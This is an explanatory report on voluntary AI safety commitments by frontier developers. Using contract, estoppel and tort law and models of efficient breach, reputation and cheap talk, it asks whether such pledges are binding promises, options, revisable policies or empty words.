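# Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies: promises, options or revisable policies

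## What a voluntary safety commitment is and when the law binds a promise

A voluntary safety commitment is a public pledge of conduct that no law required the company to make. Since 2023, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have pledged to test models before release, fund safety research, publish reports on what their models can do and, in some cases, stop if a model turns out to be too dangerous. Most of these pledges carry no penalty for breaking them, and it is seldom clear who could hold the company to them. People who follow the industry therefore disagree about whether the pledges are firm promises, reports of a policy that the company may change, options to perform or else accept some consequence, or just words.

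*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts how the US government secured eight commitments in 2023 from a group of AI companies that grew to 15. The first commitment in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) is "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it can do. Each company said it would red-team every major public release of a model more powerful than its own current best, and would check, among other things, whether the model makes it easier to build biological weapons or break into computers.

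Suppose one of them releases such a model without outside testing. Who could sue the company, and for what?

The document sets no penalty and names no enforcer. When the first companies signed, Robert Seamans, a management professor at New York University, wrote in *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House* that the pledges were voluntary and non-binding, and hence there was no enforcement mechanism. That is a fair description of the document, but a voluntary promise can still be legally binding, as every contract is voluntary too. A pledge that starts with no legal force can acquire some if somebody pays for it, quits a job because of it, or gets hurt when the company carries it out badly.

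### Who hears the pledge, and what it covers

Who could sue over a broken pledge depends a good deal on whom the company made it to. The red-teaming pledge was made to a government. Companies also make pledges to the public on their websites, to staff in recruiting and internal policy, to investors in filings and pitches, and to rivals. The same pledge can reach several of these audiences, whose legal positions differ. An investor can invoke securities law, for instance, while someone who only read the website may have no legal claim.

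Pledges between rivals are the least common and, legally, among the easiest to make binding, because each company can give its own promise in exchange for the other's. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models such deals mathematically. Developers racing for supremacy in a market can play safe or cut corners, and pairs of them may agree in advance to play safe, with breaches sanctioned by their peers or by an institution. In the model, these agreements encourage the behaviour that is best for society and avoid the over-regulation that comes from punishing every risky-looking act regardless of its true risk. The paper proposes using ordinary legal contracts to secure compliance in practice.

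A pledge's content matters as much as its audience. Some pledges concern resources. The White House list includes investing in cybersecurity and prioritizing research on societal risks, but gives no amounts. Others concern procedure, such as red-teaming, or disclosure, such as the promise on the same list to publish a report for each significant new model. Pledges can also concern stopping work. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 technology companies agreed to commitments that, as summarized in the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, included potentially halting development or deployment if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks.

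These commitments differ in how easily an outsider could spot a breach. It is easy to check whether a promised report exists, but almost impossible to tell whether a company "prioritized" research. A pledge to stop usually applies only if the company itself judges that its safeguards fall short. The pledges that would matter most in a catastrophe tend to be the hardest to check.

### When a pledge is a contract

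American contract law is mostly common law, which judges build up case by case. Lawyers often consult it through the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practicing lawyers. Restatements are not binding law, but courts frequently quote them and often adopt their rules. In general, a contract needs agreement between two sides, consideration (something each side gives in exchange for what it gets) and reasonably definite terms.

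Most AI pledges fail contract law's requirement of consideration. If a company announces that it will test its models, and nobody gives or promises anything in return, there is no bargain, however sincere the announcement. The White House pledges were probably not made in exchange for the government holding off on regulation, since the White House text describes them as a step toward a legal regime for AI, and the companies intended them to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

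Voluntary commitments may also be too indefinite to enforce. Under section 33 of the Restatement, reprinted in the University of Toledo's *Contracts in United States Common Law*, terms are certain enough if a court can use them to tell whether a breach has happened and to choose a remedy. According to Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, courts refuse to enforce indefinite promises either because the parties never meant to bind themselves or because the court has too little information to work out what they agreed. A promise of "external red-teaming" is open to both objections. As Seamans pointed out in 2023, nobody had settled which outsiders would do the testing, what criteria they would use to call a product safe, or how long they would have. A company could claim to have complied after a brief test by consultants friendly to it, and the text would give a judge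 little basis for disagreeing.

These obstacles to a binding promise are easy to remove. For example, a hospital chain could pay for access to a model under an agreement in which the developer promises six weeks of testing by a named laboratory before each upgrade. That agreement would be a contract, but normally only the hospital chain could sue for breach.

Pledges of money to charities are a partial exception. Under section 90(2) of the Restatement, a charitable subscription, which is a promise to donate, binds the donor even if the charity did nothing in response. How firmly courts should apply this rule is unsettled. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, finds the Restatement's guidance conflicting. The rule could matter to a developer that pledges a sum to an independent safety institute. It does not cover a developer's pledge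 to spend money on its own research, because that pledge promises nothing to a charity.

### When someone relied on it

A promise without consideration can still bind through promissory estoppel. H2O's open casebook page *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* gives the rule, section 90(1), in full. A company's promise is binding if the company should reasonably have expected it to lead someone to act or hold back from acting, someone did so, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The rule also covers reliance by a "third person", so a pledge to the White House could in principle support a claim by someone else who relied on it. A court may limit the remedy "as justice requires".

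In an invented case, Priya is a security researcher with a good job in Boston. She reads on a frontier developer's website that outside experts test every major model before release. Impressed, she resigns, moves to San Francisco and joins the company. Eight months later, it releases a major model that no outside expert has tested.

She would probably lose. The company would argue that the web page was not addressed to anyone in particular, that it described a practice rather than making a promise, and that the company had reserved the right to update it. She could reasonably answer that developers recruit on their reputation for safety and know that people like her read those pages. But she would also have to show injustice, which would be hard because she still has her salary.

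Suppose instead that, before accepting, Priya writes to the head of research that she will leave Boston only if outside testing is guaranteed. He replies that every major release in the next three years will get six weeks of it and that she will run the programme. She resigns and forfeits $300,000 of stock. The company then cancels the programme and her post. She now has a serious claim, because the company made a definite promise knowing she would act on it, and she lost a specific sum by doing so. Even so, a judge may well award her the $300,000 and leave the untested model on the market, because promissory estoppel protects the person who relied on the promise, and any protection for the public is incidental.

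Courts have been strict about what counts as a promise. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993) is a close parallel to a corporate pledge to government. The township had granted General Motors twelve-year tax reductions on investments at its Willow Run plant. At a public hearing in 1988, the plant manager said the latest project, given "favorable market demand", would allow the plant to "continue production and maintain continuous employment". Three years later, the company announced it was moving the work to Texas. The trial judge found that General Motors had made a promise and ordered it to keep production at the plant.

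The appeal court reversed the decision. Promissory estoppel requires an "actual, clear, and definite promise", and the judges found only hopes, expectations and the "hyperbole and puffery" that companies use when they want something. Puffery is a claim too vague to rely on reasonably. The judges added that even if there had been a promise, relying on it would have been unreasonable, because people at the hearing had complained that the company was not committing itself to anything, and the board voted for the tax break anyway.

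The judges cited an earlier case from Youngstown, Ohio. According to Quimbee's *Local 1330, United Steel Workers v. United States Steel Corp*, managers urged workers at two unprofitable mills to raise productivity to avoid closure, and the workers made the effort. The Michigan Court of Appeals said the company had also given assurances that it would not close a plant as long as it was profitable. The workers had clearly relied on what they were told, but the assurances did not oblige the company to keep the mills open.

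Under this test, the red-teaming pledge is stronger than the plant manager's speech in one respect. "Commit to" is the language of promising, and the companies said what they would do, while the manager said what a project would allow. The pledge is weaker on reliance. Seamans called the pledges non-binding the week the companies made them, and a defendant can use such comments, as General Motors used the complaints at the hearing, to argue that everyone knew there was no binding promise. Repeating that AI pledges bind nobody therefore makes it less reasonable to rely on them, which makes the statement truer. But these rulings come from one state court and one federal circuit, and a judge elsewhere could be more willing to enforce a pledge with dates and numbers.

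### When carelessness hurts someone

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, offers two routes to liability. In one, the pledge itself creates the duty. Under section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who undertakes a service for another, and should recognize that it is necessary to protect third parties, can be liable to them for performing it without reasonable care. The service can be free, because this duty doesn't require consideration. Advocate's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* lists physical harm among the elements California requires. The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed to the victim, or that the harm resulted from someone's reliance on the undertaking.

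The plaintiff must first show an actual undertaking. In Kansas, this means showing that the defendant took on an obligation by affirmative action or intended to render services for someone else's benefit. A developer that tests its own model will argue that it did so for its own benefit. An outside laboratory that tests the model for the developer fits the rule more closely, but there is little precedent even for that case. When the California Court of Appeal considered whether a safety consultant owes a duty to its client's workers, it noted that the state's Supreme Court had never applied the elements of an undertaking claim to one.

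Wal-Mart's code of conduct for its suppliers shows that a company can publish a standard without taking on a legal duty. The code, as the Ninth Circuit quotes it, said that Wal-Mart or its agent "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to monitor working conditions. Workers at foreign suppliers sued, arguing among other things that Wal-Mart had negligently failed to monitor conditions. According to Overtime Law Blog, the court held that Wal-Mart owed them no duty to monitor under any of their four negligence theories, including negligent undertaking. Part of the reasoning, as the law firm Littler summarizes it, was that Wal-Mart's right to monitor under its supply contracts did not create a duty to do so. An AI company's safety framework (a published document linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards) could be read the same way if it sets out what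 the company may inspect, test or pause.

A company might also pledge to test and never start. In *Daugherty v. Fuller Engineering Service Corp*, a dissenting judge pointed to the Restatement's comments, under which a party can be liable for failing to complete an undertaking as well as for performing it badly. Where the defendant had not acted, the majority required reliance by the injured person, while the dissenter thought reliance by whoever received the undertaking was enough. This difference could decide a case about an AI pledge. Hardly anyone hurt in a cyberattack will have read the White House commitments, but a government agency might well have skipped its own tests because a company had promised to run them.

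The other tort route is ordinary negligence. A company must take reasonable care whether or not it has made a pledge, but the pledge is evidence of what reasonable care involves. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes how one company adopts a practice, others follow, experts come to endorse it, and a court looks at what similar companies do when deciding whether a defendant was careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, go further and argue that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force". They rely on a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was at fault for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same logic, they argue, a developer with no plan for halting a dangerous system has already breached its duty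 of care, because guidance from the US standards agency NIST recommends such a plan.

This is an argument by computer scientists and philosophers, not a court ruling, and it probably goes too far. NIST describes its framework as voluntary, and a company is liable for lacking a plan only if the lack of it causes someone's injury. A more modest claim is sounder, that a company's written policy is good evidence that it foresaw a risk and knew of a precaution. If the company then skipped the precaution, a jury may infer that it was negligent. The policy doesn't set the legal standard, though, because a company can break its own rules without being negligent if they are stricter than reasonable care.

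In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability but warns that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose novel risks. The same threat gives them a reason to keep their pledges vague, because a precise pledge is better evidence for a plaintiff.

Both routes are usually available only after harm has occurred. Because negligence law compensates for injury, a plaintiff normally needs one to have a case, and must also show that proper testing would have caught the flaw and that the company would have acted on it. Ramakrishnan notes that if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauds a customer, existing doctrine gives the customer no negligence claim against the developer, because the duty of care covers purely economic or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. The suits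 now reaching American courts also came after alleged harm, and several concern suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that compensation would not be feasible. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases so that developers face some of the deterrence before a catastrophe happens.

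### Unenforced and unenforceable

The law can bind a promise in three other ways. Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its promises to consumers. The law-firm note *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) called the White House pledges enforceable on that ground. Under securities law, investors can sue a company that misled them about something material, including its safety practices. A legislature can also turn a pledge into a statutory duty, as California did when it required frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents.

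A pledge is unenforceable if nobody would have a claim even with every fact proved. It is unenforced if somebody has a claim, or could come to have one, but no court or agency has acted on it, perhaps because the breach is secret, the agency has other priorities, or nobody has been hurt yet. The Center for AI Safety conflates these two conditions when it calls company safety policies "voluntary and unenforceable". The bare red-teaming pledge is very likely unenforceable as a contract, but it may only be unenforced as a statement to consumers or as evidence in a negligence suit. A company that breaks an unenforced pledge takes a legal risk, which its lawyers will weigh even if no one ever sues.

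The company also has some control over whether its pledge is legally binding. It can name the tester and the number of weeks, and put both in a contract with a customer or a rival who would have good reason to sue if the company broke it. Most developers could have done this for at least some of their pledges. Not doing so is weak evidence that a company wanted a way out, perhaps the option to break its word and accept the consequences. The evidence is weak because a cautious lawyer would advise against such a contract even if the company fully intended to keep its pledge.

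## How to tell a promise from an option, a revisable policy or empty words

A company that keeps its pledge out of any contract may want the freedom to break the pledge and accept the consequences. Some lawyers think a party to any contract has that freedom anyway. The classic statement of this view is *The Path of the Law* (1897), by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes.

### Perform or pay

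To separate law from morals, Holmes imagined a "bad man" who ignores his neighbours' ethical rules but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man wants a lawyer only to predict what the courts will do to him. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax on the same act, because he pays the same either way. Holmes therefore treated a contractual duty as just a prediction that whoever fails to perform will have to pay damages. He cited in support Lord Coke, a seventeenth-century English judge who blocked a suit to force a man to grant a lease he had promised. Coke reasoned that the man had meant to keep a choice between granting the lease and paying damages. Holmes conceded that courts sometimes order people to perform and imprison those who refuse, but he thought these cases too few to build a theory on.

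His definition gives an odd result for a safety pledge that isn't a contract. A court won't award contract damages for breaking the pledge, so the company has no duty under contract law to keep it. But the company doesn't have an option to test or pay either, because nobody can make it pay. Anyone who reads such a pledge as an option has to point to some other consequence of breaking it, usually the loss of customers, staff and goodwill.

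In the 1970s scholars of law and economics turned Holmes's prediction into something closer to a recommendation, the theory of efficient breach. In its simplest version, as *Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014) describes it, the law should award expectation damages because they give people a reason to perform when, and only when, performing makes society better off overall. Expectation damages are the sum that leaves the other party as well off as performance would have.

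The following example of this uses figures from Markovits and Schwartz (2011), *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, scaled up to thousands of dollars. A buyer values a machine at $10,000. The seller can build it for $6,000, and competition keeps the price at $6,000, so the buyer stands to gain $4,000. Then the cost of building it jumps to $15,000. The seller would now lose $9,000 by delivering but only $4,000 by refusing, because he would owe the buyer the gain she expected. He refuses and pays her, which leaves her as well off as if she had the machine, and nobody spends $15,000 making something worth $10,000.

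The seller in this story holds something like a financial option. *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* reports the view that expectation damages can look like a "call option" because they let the promisor decide whether to perform or pay. *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker* sides outright with Holmes and treats breach as an event that triggers a payment, not a wrong. But *Who Chooses and Who Gets What* (2007) points out that the efficient-breach argument would work just as well if the seller had only the power, and not the right, to perform or pay. Every AI company has the power to break a safety pledge. The promise and option readings differ on whether it also has the right, so a list of broken pledges can't show which reading is correct.

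### What the promisor promised

The best-known opponent of this view is Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor. In *Contract as Promise*, an article looking back on his 1981 book of the same name, Fried (2019) still derives contract law from the idea that free people can achieve more if they can bind themselves to one another. He argues that the whole point of a promise is to get someone to rely on its being kept. A donor who regrets a gift can't simply take it back, and Fried sees no reason why someone who regrets a promise should be able to.

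Charles Fried does not conclude that courts should force people to perform. In *The Convergence of Contract and Promise* he denied that awarding damages departs from the morality of promising, and in 2019 he added that people can make second-order promises about what will happen if the main one fails. He also admitted that his original account of expectation damages, among other things, was too simple or just wrong. Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Holmesian Bad Man Flubs His Entrance*, notes that other liberal theorists have argued just as hard from the same moral premise for specific performance, a court order to do the promised thing. So people can agree that a pledge is a real promise and still disagree about whether a company that fails to perform owes the original test, a substitute safeguard or money.

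Shiffrin, in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), is stricter. She argues that a person is morally required to keep a promise unless the promisee agrees otherwise, and that money is an adequate substitute only when performance has become impossible or very difficult. She imagines someone who solemnly promises to do something, adds that he may not do it if something better comes along, and asks the other person not to hold it against him. In her view, this isn't a promise, because the later words cancel the first ones.

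She does allow looser commitments. Someone who says "I promise to be there if I can" may stay away to meet a deadline that already existed, but must turn down new invitations that clash. Much of the language in AI companies' pledges could work like this. A company that "aims" to give outside experts six weeks with each model has made less than a solemn promise, but it shouldn't schedule a launch in five weeks and then use the launch date as an excuse for giving them less time.

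Shiffrin also considers promises by businesses, and she comes close to the conditional reading, on which a pledge binds only while rivals accept similar limits. She allows that a business's breach may be understandable if its competitors break their promises freely, keeping its own would put it at a severe disadvantage, and it can't change the terms of competition alone. But this is an excuse for breaking a promise, not a condition that was part of the promise all along. A company that wants its pledge to depend on its rivals can include an escape clause at the start.

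Markovits and Schwartz defend damages but reject the theory of efficient breach, which they say explains nothing. If the parties can bargain easily, a buyer with a right to the machine will sell that right back to the seller. She will charge the $4,000 she would have gained plus a share of the $5,000 that the two of them together save if he doesn't build it, so the wasteful machine goes unbuilt whatever the remedy. They propose that the seller promised from the beginning either to deliver the machine or to hand over the buyer's gain. A seller who pays has therefore kept his contract, and he breaks it only if he does neither. The buyer accepts this arrangement because it gets her a lower price. If she had a right to the machine, the seller would charge more at the start because he might have to buy back that right.

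Lawyers have long resisted this sort of reading. Markovits and Schwartz themselves quote Frederick Pollock, who wrote in 1881 that a man ordering from his tailor wants "the coat, not an insurance against not having the coat". Shiffrin (2012), in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?*, objects that people who would choose damages as a remedy haven't thereby promised damages. If you agree to paint my house, we have said "paint", not "paint or pay". And if I sue for breach, I need only show that you didn't paint it, not that you also failed to pay me. For ordinary contracts, her argument seems the stronger one. Even if it isn't, Markovits and Schwartz limit their claim to commercial deals, and they call it a category mistake to offer a friend $50 as compensation for cancelling dinner.

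### Why efficient breach fits safety pledges badly

Nobody buys a pledge to the public, so nobody gets a lower price in exchange for letting the company withdraw. That removes the best argument that the people who heard the pledge agreed to an alternative to keeping it. The closest equivalent to a purchase would be a government holding off on regulation in return for the pledge, and the White House commitments do not appear to have been a bargain of that kind.

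Compensation is missing too. The seller of the machine made his breach harmless by paying the buyer $4,000. When a developer skips a promised test, its reputation may suffer, but the money it loses doesn't go to the people it has put at risk. If hospital customers leave for a rival, the rival gains. If a hacker uses the untested model to empty someone's bank account, that person gets nothing from the developer's lost sales.

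The company's loss also won't match the harm, except by luck. Suppose a test would cost $10 billion, mostly in delay, and skipping it would cost the company $2 billion in lost trust but expose outsiders to $30 billion in expected losses. The company skips the test, which leaves it $8 billion better off and society $20 billion worse off. Conversely, if a test costs $1 billion and prevents only $500 million of harm, a company that fears losing $2 billion of trust will run it anyway. Expectation damages avoid both errors because a court measures them by what the promisee lost. Customers and journalists instead respond to what they notice, how bad it looks, and whether they have alternatives.

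A seller and a buyer can also renegotiate, but the public can't collectively agree to release a company from its pledge. For the largest harms, there may be nobody left to compensate or no sum big enough, and Weil's proposal for punitive damages tries to fill this gap in liability. Calling a broken safety pledge an efficient breach therefore relies on a justification that applies when the other side is compensated.

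### A company that keeps its pledge nine times in ten

The option reading can describe a company's behavior well even if it poorly describes what the company said. A company that treats its pledge as an option keeps it only if doing so would harm the company less than breaking it would, counting lost trust, departing staff and any trouble with officials.

Suppose P is $2 billion and C varies from year to year. In most years (probability 0.6), the promised test fits the schedule and costs nothing extra. In some years (0.3), it delays a release at a cost of $1 billion. In a few (0.1), a rival is about to take the market, and waiting would cost $10 billion. The company runs the test in the first two cases but not in the third, so it keeps its pledge 90% of the time and breaks it only when keeping it is most expensive.

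A company that treats the same pledge as a promise would keep it every time, at an expected cost of $1.3 billion a year. The company with the option spends an average of $500 million a year: $300 million on the delays it accepts and $200 million on breaches. Being free to break the pledge therefore saves it an average of $800 million a year. The two companies still look identical in nine years out of ten.

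An outsider who starts out thinking a promise and an option equally likely, and who sees one year of compliance without knowing what it cost, should raise the probability of a promise only to about 53%. Ten years of compliance would raise it to 74%, because a company with an option has about a 35% chance of going ten years without meeting the expensive case. But if the outsider can see that testing was cheap in all ten years, the record is no evidence at all, since both companies were certain to comply. A single year of compliance at a cost of $10 billion would be enough to distinguish a promise from an option.

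These distinctions are less clear in practice than in the model, because outsiders can't observe C or P. Journalists and officials also tend to watch more closely in years when keeping a commitment is expensive, so P may rise along with C. A company that keeps its word at great expense may have done so only because it judged that breaking it would hurt it more. A promise can also have legitimate limits, so a company that stops testing because its laboratory has burned down hasn't shown that its commitment was only an option.

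Company law probably doesn't require directors to treat a safety pledge as an option, even though they owe duties to shareholders and $10 billion may be at stake. Shiffrin considers whether directors must break a contract when doing so is clearly profitable, and thinks the question is probably academic. Directors could defend keeping the contract by citing reputational costs or the company's mission statement, and courts generally defer to such business judgments. The same defence should be open to directors who keep a safety pledge, so a company that says the law forced it to break one needs to explain why that defence was unavailable.

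### What future trust is worth

If lost trust is the only penalty, P depends on how long the company expects to profit from being trusted. The standard theory comes from two papers. Lester Telser, in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), studied agreements that no court will enforce, where the only sanction is that the other side stops dealing with you. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), applied similar reasoning to sellers whose quality buyers can't judge before they buy. Such a seller stays honest if customers pay a premium for honesty and would all leave after discovering that it had cheated.

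Suppose being trusted brings a company a profit of T each year, starting next year, and the company values a dollar next year at d dollars today, where d is less than 1. Future trust is then worth dT + d²T + d³T + … = T × d/(1 − d) today. The company keeps the pledge if the one-time gain from breaking it is no greater than that sum.

With T at $1 billion, the limit is $9 billion if d is 0.9 and $1 billion if d is 0.5. The $2 billion penalty in the earlier example corresponds to a d of two-thirds. A company with a d of 0.4 would value its future trust at about $670 million, and would break its pledge even in the year when testing cost $1 billion. It would keep its pledge 60% of the time instead of 90%, without any change in the pledge, its customers or the cost of testing.

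d depends on both a company's impatience and the chance that the relationship will still matter next year. A company that discounts money by 5% a year, but thinks there is a 47% chance that the AI race will be settled within twelve months, has a d of about 0.5. Reputation therefore restrains companies less when they expect the race to end soon. If the losers will be gone and customers will have to buy from the winner whether or not they trust it, a reputation for honesty will be worth little to any company after the race. The gain from cutting corners is probably also largest just before the end. Telser's analysis implies that if the final date is known, nothing deters cheating in the last period, so nothing deters it in the period before, and so on back to the start of the agreement.

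Real races seldom have a known last day, and a company that is hiring and raising money for the next five years isn't acting as if it expects one. It might even need more trust after winning, because governments would be deciding whether to let it operate. Under the theory, a company's beliefs about the timing of the race are still evidence about its pledges, and people who judge pledges by their wording alone would miss that evidence.

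Klein and Leffler make two further assumptions that matter for safety. The first is that cheated customers find out. If outsiders have only a one-in-three chance of ever discovering a breach, the $9 billion limit falls to $3 billion, and the odds may be worse for a pledge about private testing. The second is that cheating hurts the customers themselves. An AI company's customers may want the fastest model, while the risk from a skipped test falls on people who never bought anything. Climate targets whose deadlines have passed offer some evidence on whether markets punish broken pledges at all.

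### Plans that a company may change

Reading a commitment as a revisable policy doesn't require a penalty or an option. A restaurant that posts its opening hours hasn't promised to keep them forever. Customers have grounds to complain if the door is locked during the posted hours, but not if the restaurant has posted new ones. As Shiffrin notes, people use context to tell promises from declarations of intention, and a person can make a promise without saying "I promise".

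So a company with a policy still has to describe its present intentions truthfully, follow the published version until it publishes another, and announce a change early enough for people who relied on the old version to adjust. The duty to announce changes in advance separates a policy from an option, because a company exercising an option can break the old text while leaving it on its website. A company that rewrites its framework the night before a launch has technically revised its policy, but it has given people who relied on the old version almost no time to adjust.

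The policy reading is also attractive for a practical reason, which is that a company could never correct a mistake in a public pledge if every such pledge were a promise in the strict sense. A promise to one person ends when that person releases the promisor. A government could perhaps release companies from a pledge made to it, but no one can release them on behalf of everybody who read a website. This doesn't mean companies may revise whatever they like. A company that wants readers to treat a statement as revisable can say so in the statement.

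### Words that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it. In this report, the term also implies that the sender loses nothing by abandoning the statement later. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry information when the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing, and that it carries less as their interests diverge.

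Their best-known example can be applied to safety commitments. Suppose a developer's commitment to safety can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the figure. A regulator wants to grant freedom equal to the true figure, and the developer always wants 0.1 more. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would overstate its commitment by 0.1, so exact figures are useless. The regulator can still believe a cruder message, in which the developer says only whether its commitment is below or above 0.3. The regulator then grants the average of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it gains nothing by lying, and developers on either side of the line prefer to tell the truth. Once the developer wants 0.25 more than the regulator does,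 even this message is no longer credible, and the regulator should ignore whatever it hears.

In the crude version, the admission ("below 0.3") is much more informative than the boast ("above 0.3"), because the boast covers most of the range. A company's general assurance that it takes safety seriously is a boast of this kind.

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about AI companies. She argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably go on to behave that way. She suggests asking how easily a company could send the same signal without doing what the signal stands for. But the signals that are hardest to fake may be so burdensome that a company sending them can't compete. She also warns against treating every misleading signal as a lie, because audiences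 can come to read a statement in ways its author never intended.

Some pledges help companies put off regulation, so they are neither sincere promises nor empty words. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) models companies that restrain themselves to avoid regulation. Campaigning for a law takes money and effort, so companies can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves just enough that it is no longer worthwhile.

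Suppose a safety statute would be worth $5 billion to the public, compared with no safeguards at all, and that getting it passed would cost campaigners $2 billion. If companies do nothing, the campaign goes ahead, for a net gain of $3 billion. If companies voluntarily supply safeguards worth $3.1 billion, the statute would add only $1.9 billion, less than the campaign would cost, so the campaigners don't pursue it. The companies avoid the stricter rule, and the public gains $3.1 billion instead of $3 billion. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identify conditions under which everyone gains this way. They also found that American companies cut their toxic releases more in states where conservation groups had more members, using membership as a measure of the threat of regulation.

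The companies in that model actually cut their pollution, whereas an AI company may only pledge to be careful. If campaigners stop campaigning because of a pledge, the company's main reason to honour it is the chance that they will start again. Such a pledge can be expected to hold while a bill is moving through the legislature and to weaken once the bill has failed. This is the option model again, with most of P coming from the threat of a statute.

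### Seven tests

Evidence about a pledge can bear on what the company's words entitled people to expect or on what the company privately meant to do, and the two can differ. Holmes insisted that a contract depends on what the parties said, not on what each had in mind. By the same standard, a company can't turn a promise into an option through a reservation it kept to itself. If it made a promise but treated it as an option, its audience has a fair complaint. The meaning of a pledge can also vary by audience. A sentence that is a policy for readers of a website may be a promise to an engineer who heard it in a job interview.

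The wording of a commitment is the easiest evidence to get. "We will" suggests a promise, and "we currently plan to" suggests a revisable policy. An option would state what the company can do instead, such as pay a sum to a safety institute if it skips a test. Wording is less reliable evidence because lawyers soften the language of companies that fully intend to do what they say, and publicists strengthen the language of companies that don't.

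How a company acts when keeping its commitment is against its interests is the most telling evidence, for the reason given in the option model, but also the rarest. A company that has pledged to stop if its safeguards are inadequate can avoid having to stop by never concluding that they are inadequate.

When a company departs from a pledge, it matters whether it gave notice before or after, and whether its reasons fit what it said when it made the pledge. If it relies on a condition about its rivals, it should be able to point to that condition in the original text. But giving notice takes little effort, and good reasons are easy to find afterwards. Where a statute requires notice, giving it is not evidence of the company's intentions.

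Internal budgets and powers are harder to fake than words. A company that means to pause if necessary will have given someone the authority to order a pause and planned for the lost revenue. But outsiders seldom see these arrangements. Safety spending can also serve ordinary commercial ends, since customers dislike unreliable models too, and an executive may hold a formal veto that everyone knows he will never use.

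Companies choose their words more carefully when a false statement could get them sued, so it helps to compare a company's website with what it tells investors or a judge. A gap between the two suggests that the website overstated the commitment. But it might only mean that the lawyers wanted to warn about every possible risk, or that a defendant wanted to persuade a court that nobody could have relied on its promises, as General Motors did.

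When a company departs from a safety pledge, the reactions of people who relied on it show how they understood it. If staff resign, customers cancel or officials reopen a bill, they probably took the pledge as more than a passing statement of plans. Silence is harder to interpret, since people may stay quiet because they never believed the pledge, own stock in the company or have no better alternative.

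The last test is whether the company supports making its pledge enforceable. In the numerical example, a law requiring the test every year would cost nothing extra for a company that already meant to run it every year, but $800 million a year for a company that treats its pledge as an option. Opposing such a law is therefore some evidence that the pledge is an option. But a sincere company may oppose a bill because it is badly drafted, and an insincere one may support a weak bill to prevent a stronger one, or a burdensome bill because it would hurt smaller rivals more.

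| Test | Promise | Option | Policy | Conditional pledge | Cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | "We will", with dates and few exceptions | A stated alternative to performing | "We currently plan to", with a procedure for changes | An escape clause that names rivals' conduct | Warm and vague, with nothing to check |
| Conduct when performance is costly | Performs, unless it has a serious excuse | Performs only if breach would cost more | Performs until it has announced a change | Performs while rivals accept similar limits | Does whatever it would have done anyway |
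| Notice and reasons on departure | Seeks release or makes amends | Accepts the cost and may give no notice | Gives early notice and explains what changed | Shows that the stated condition has failed | Lets the pledge lapse without comment |
| Internal budgets and powers | Money set aside and someone able to stop a release | Estimates of what a breach would cost | Staff who apply and review the policy | Staff who track what rivals do | Little beyond communications |
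| Statements made under legal liability | Match the public pledge | Warn that the company may not perform | Warn that the policy may change | Repeat the condition | Describe the pledge as an aspiration |
| Reactions of those who relied | A sense of betrayal and demands for performance | Demands for payment, or a switch to a rival | Disappointment, and anger only if the change was secret | A dispute over whether the condition failed | Few people had relied on it |
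| Support for enforcement | Supports binding rules that match the pledge | Opposes rules that raise the cost of breach | Accepts disclosure rules but resists fixed standards | Supports rules that bind every rival | Supports only rules that change nothing |

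## The pledges made to governments in 2023 and 2024

Pledges to governments are well suited to these tests because many companies signed the same text and outsiders tracked what they did afterwards. The White House commitments came first.

### Eight commitments and their limits

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Besides red-teaming, the companies committed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, prioritize research on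 societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

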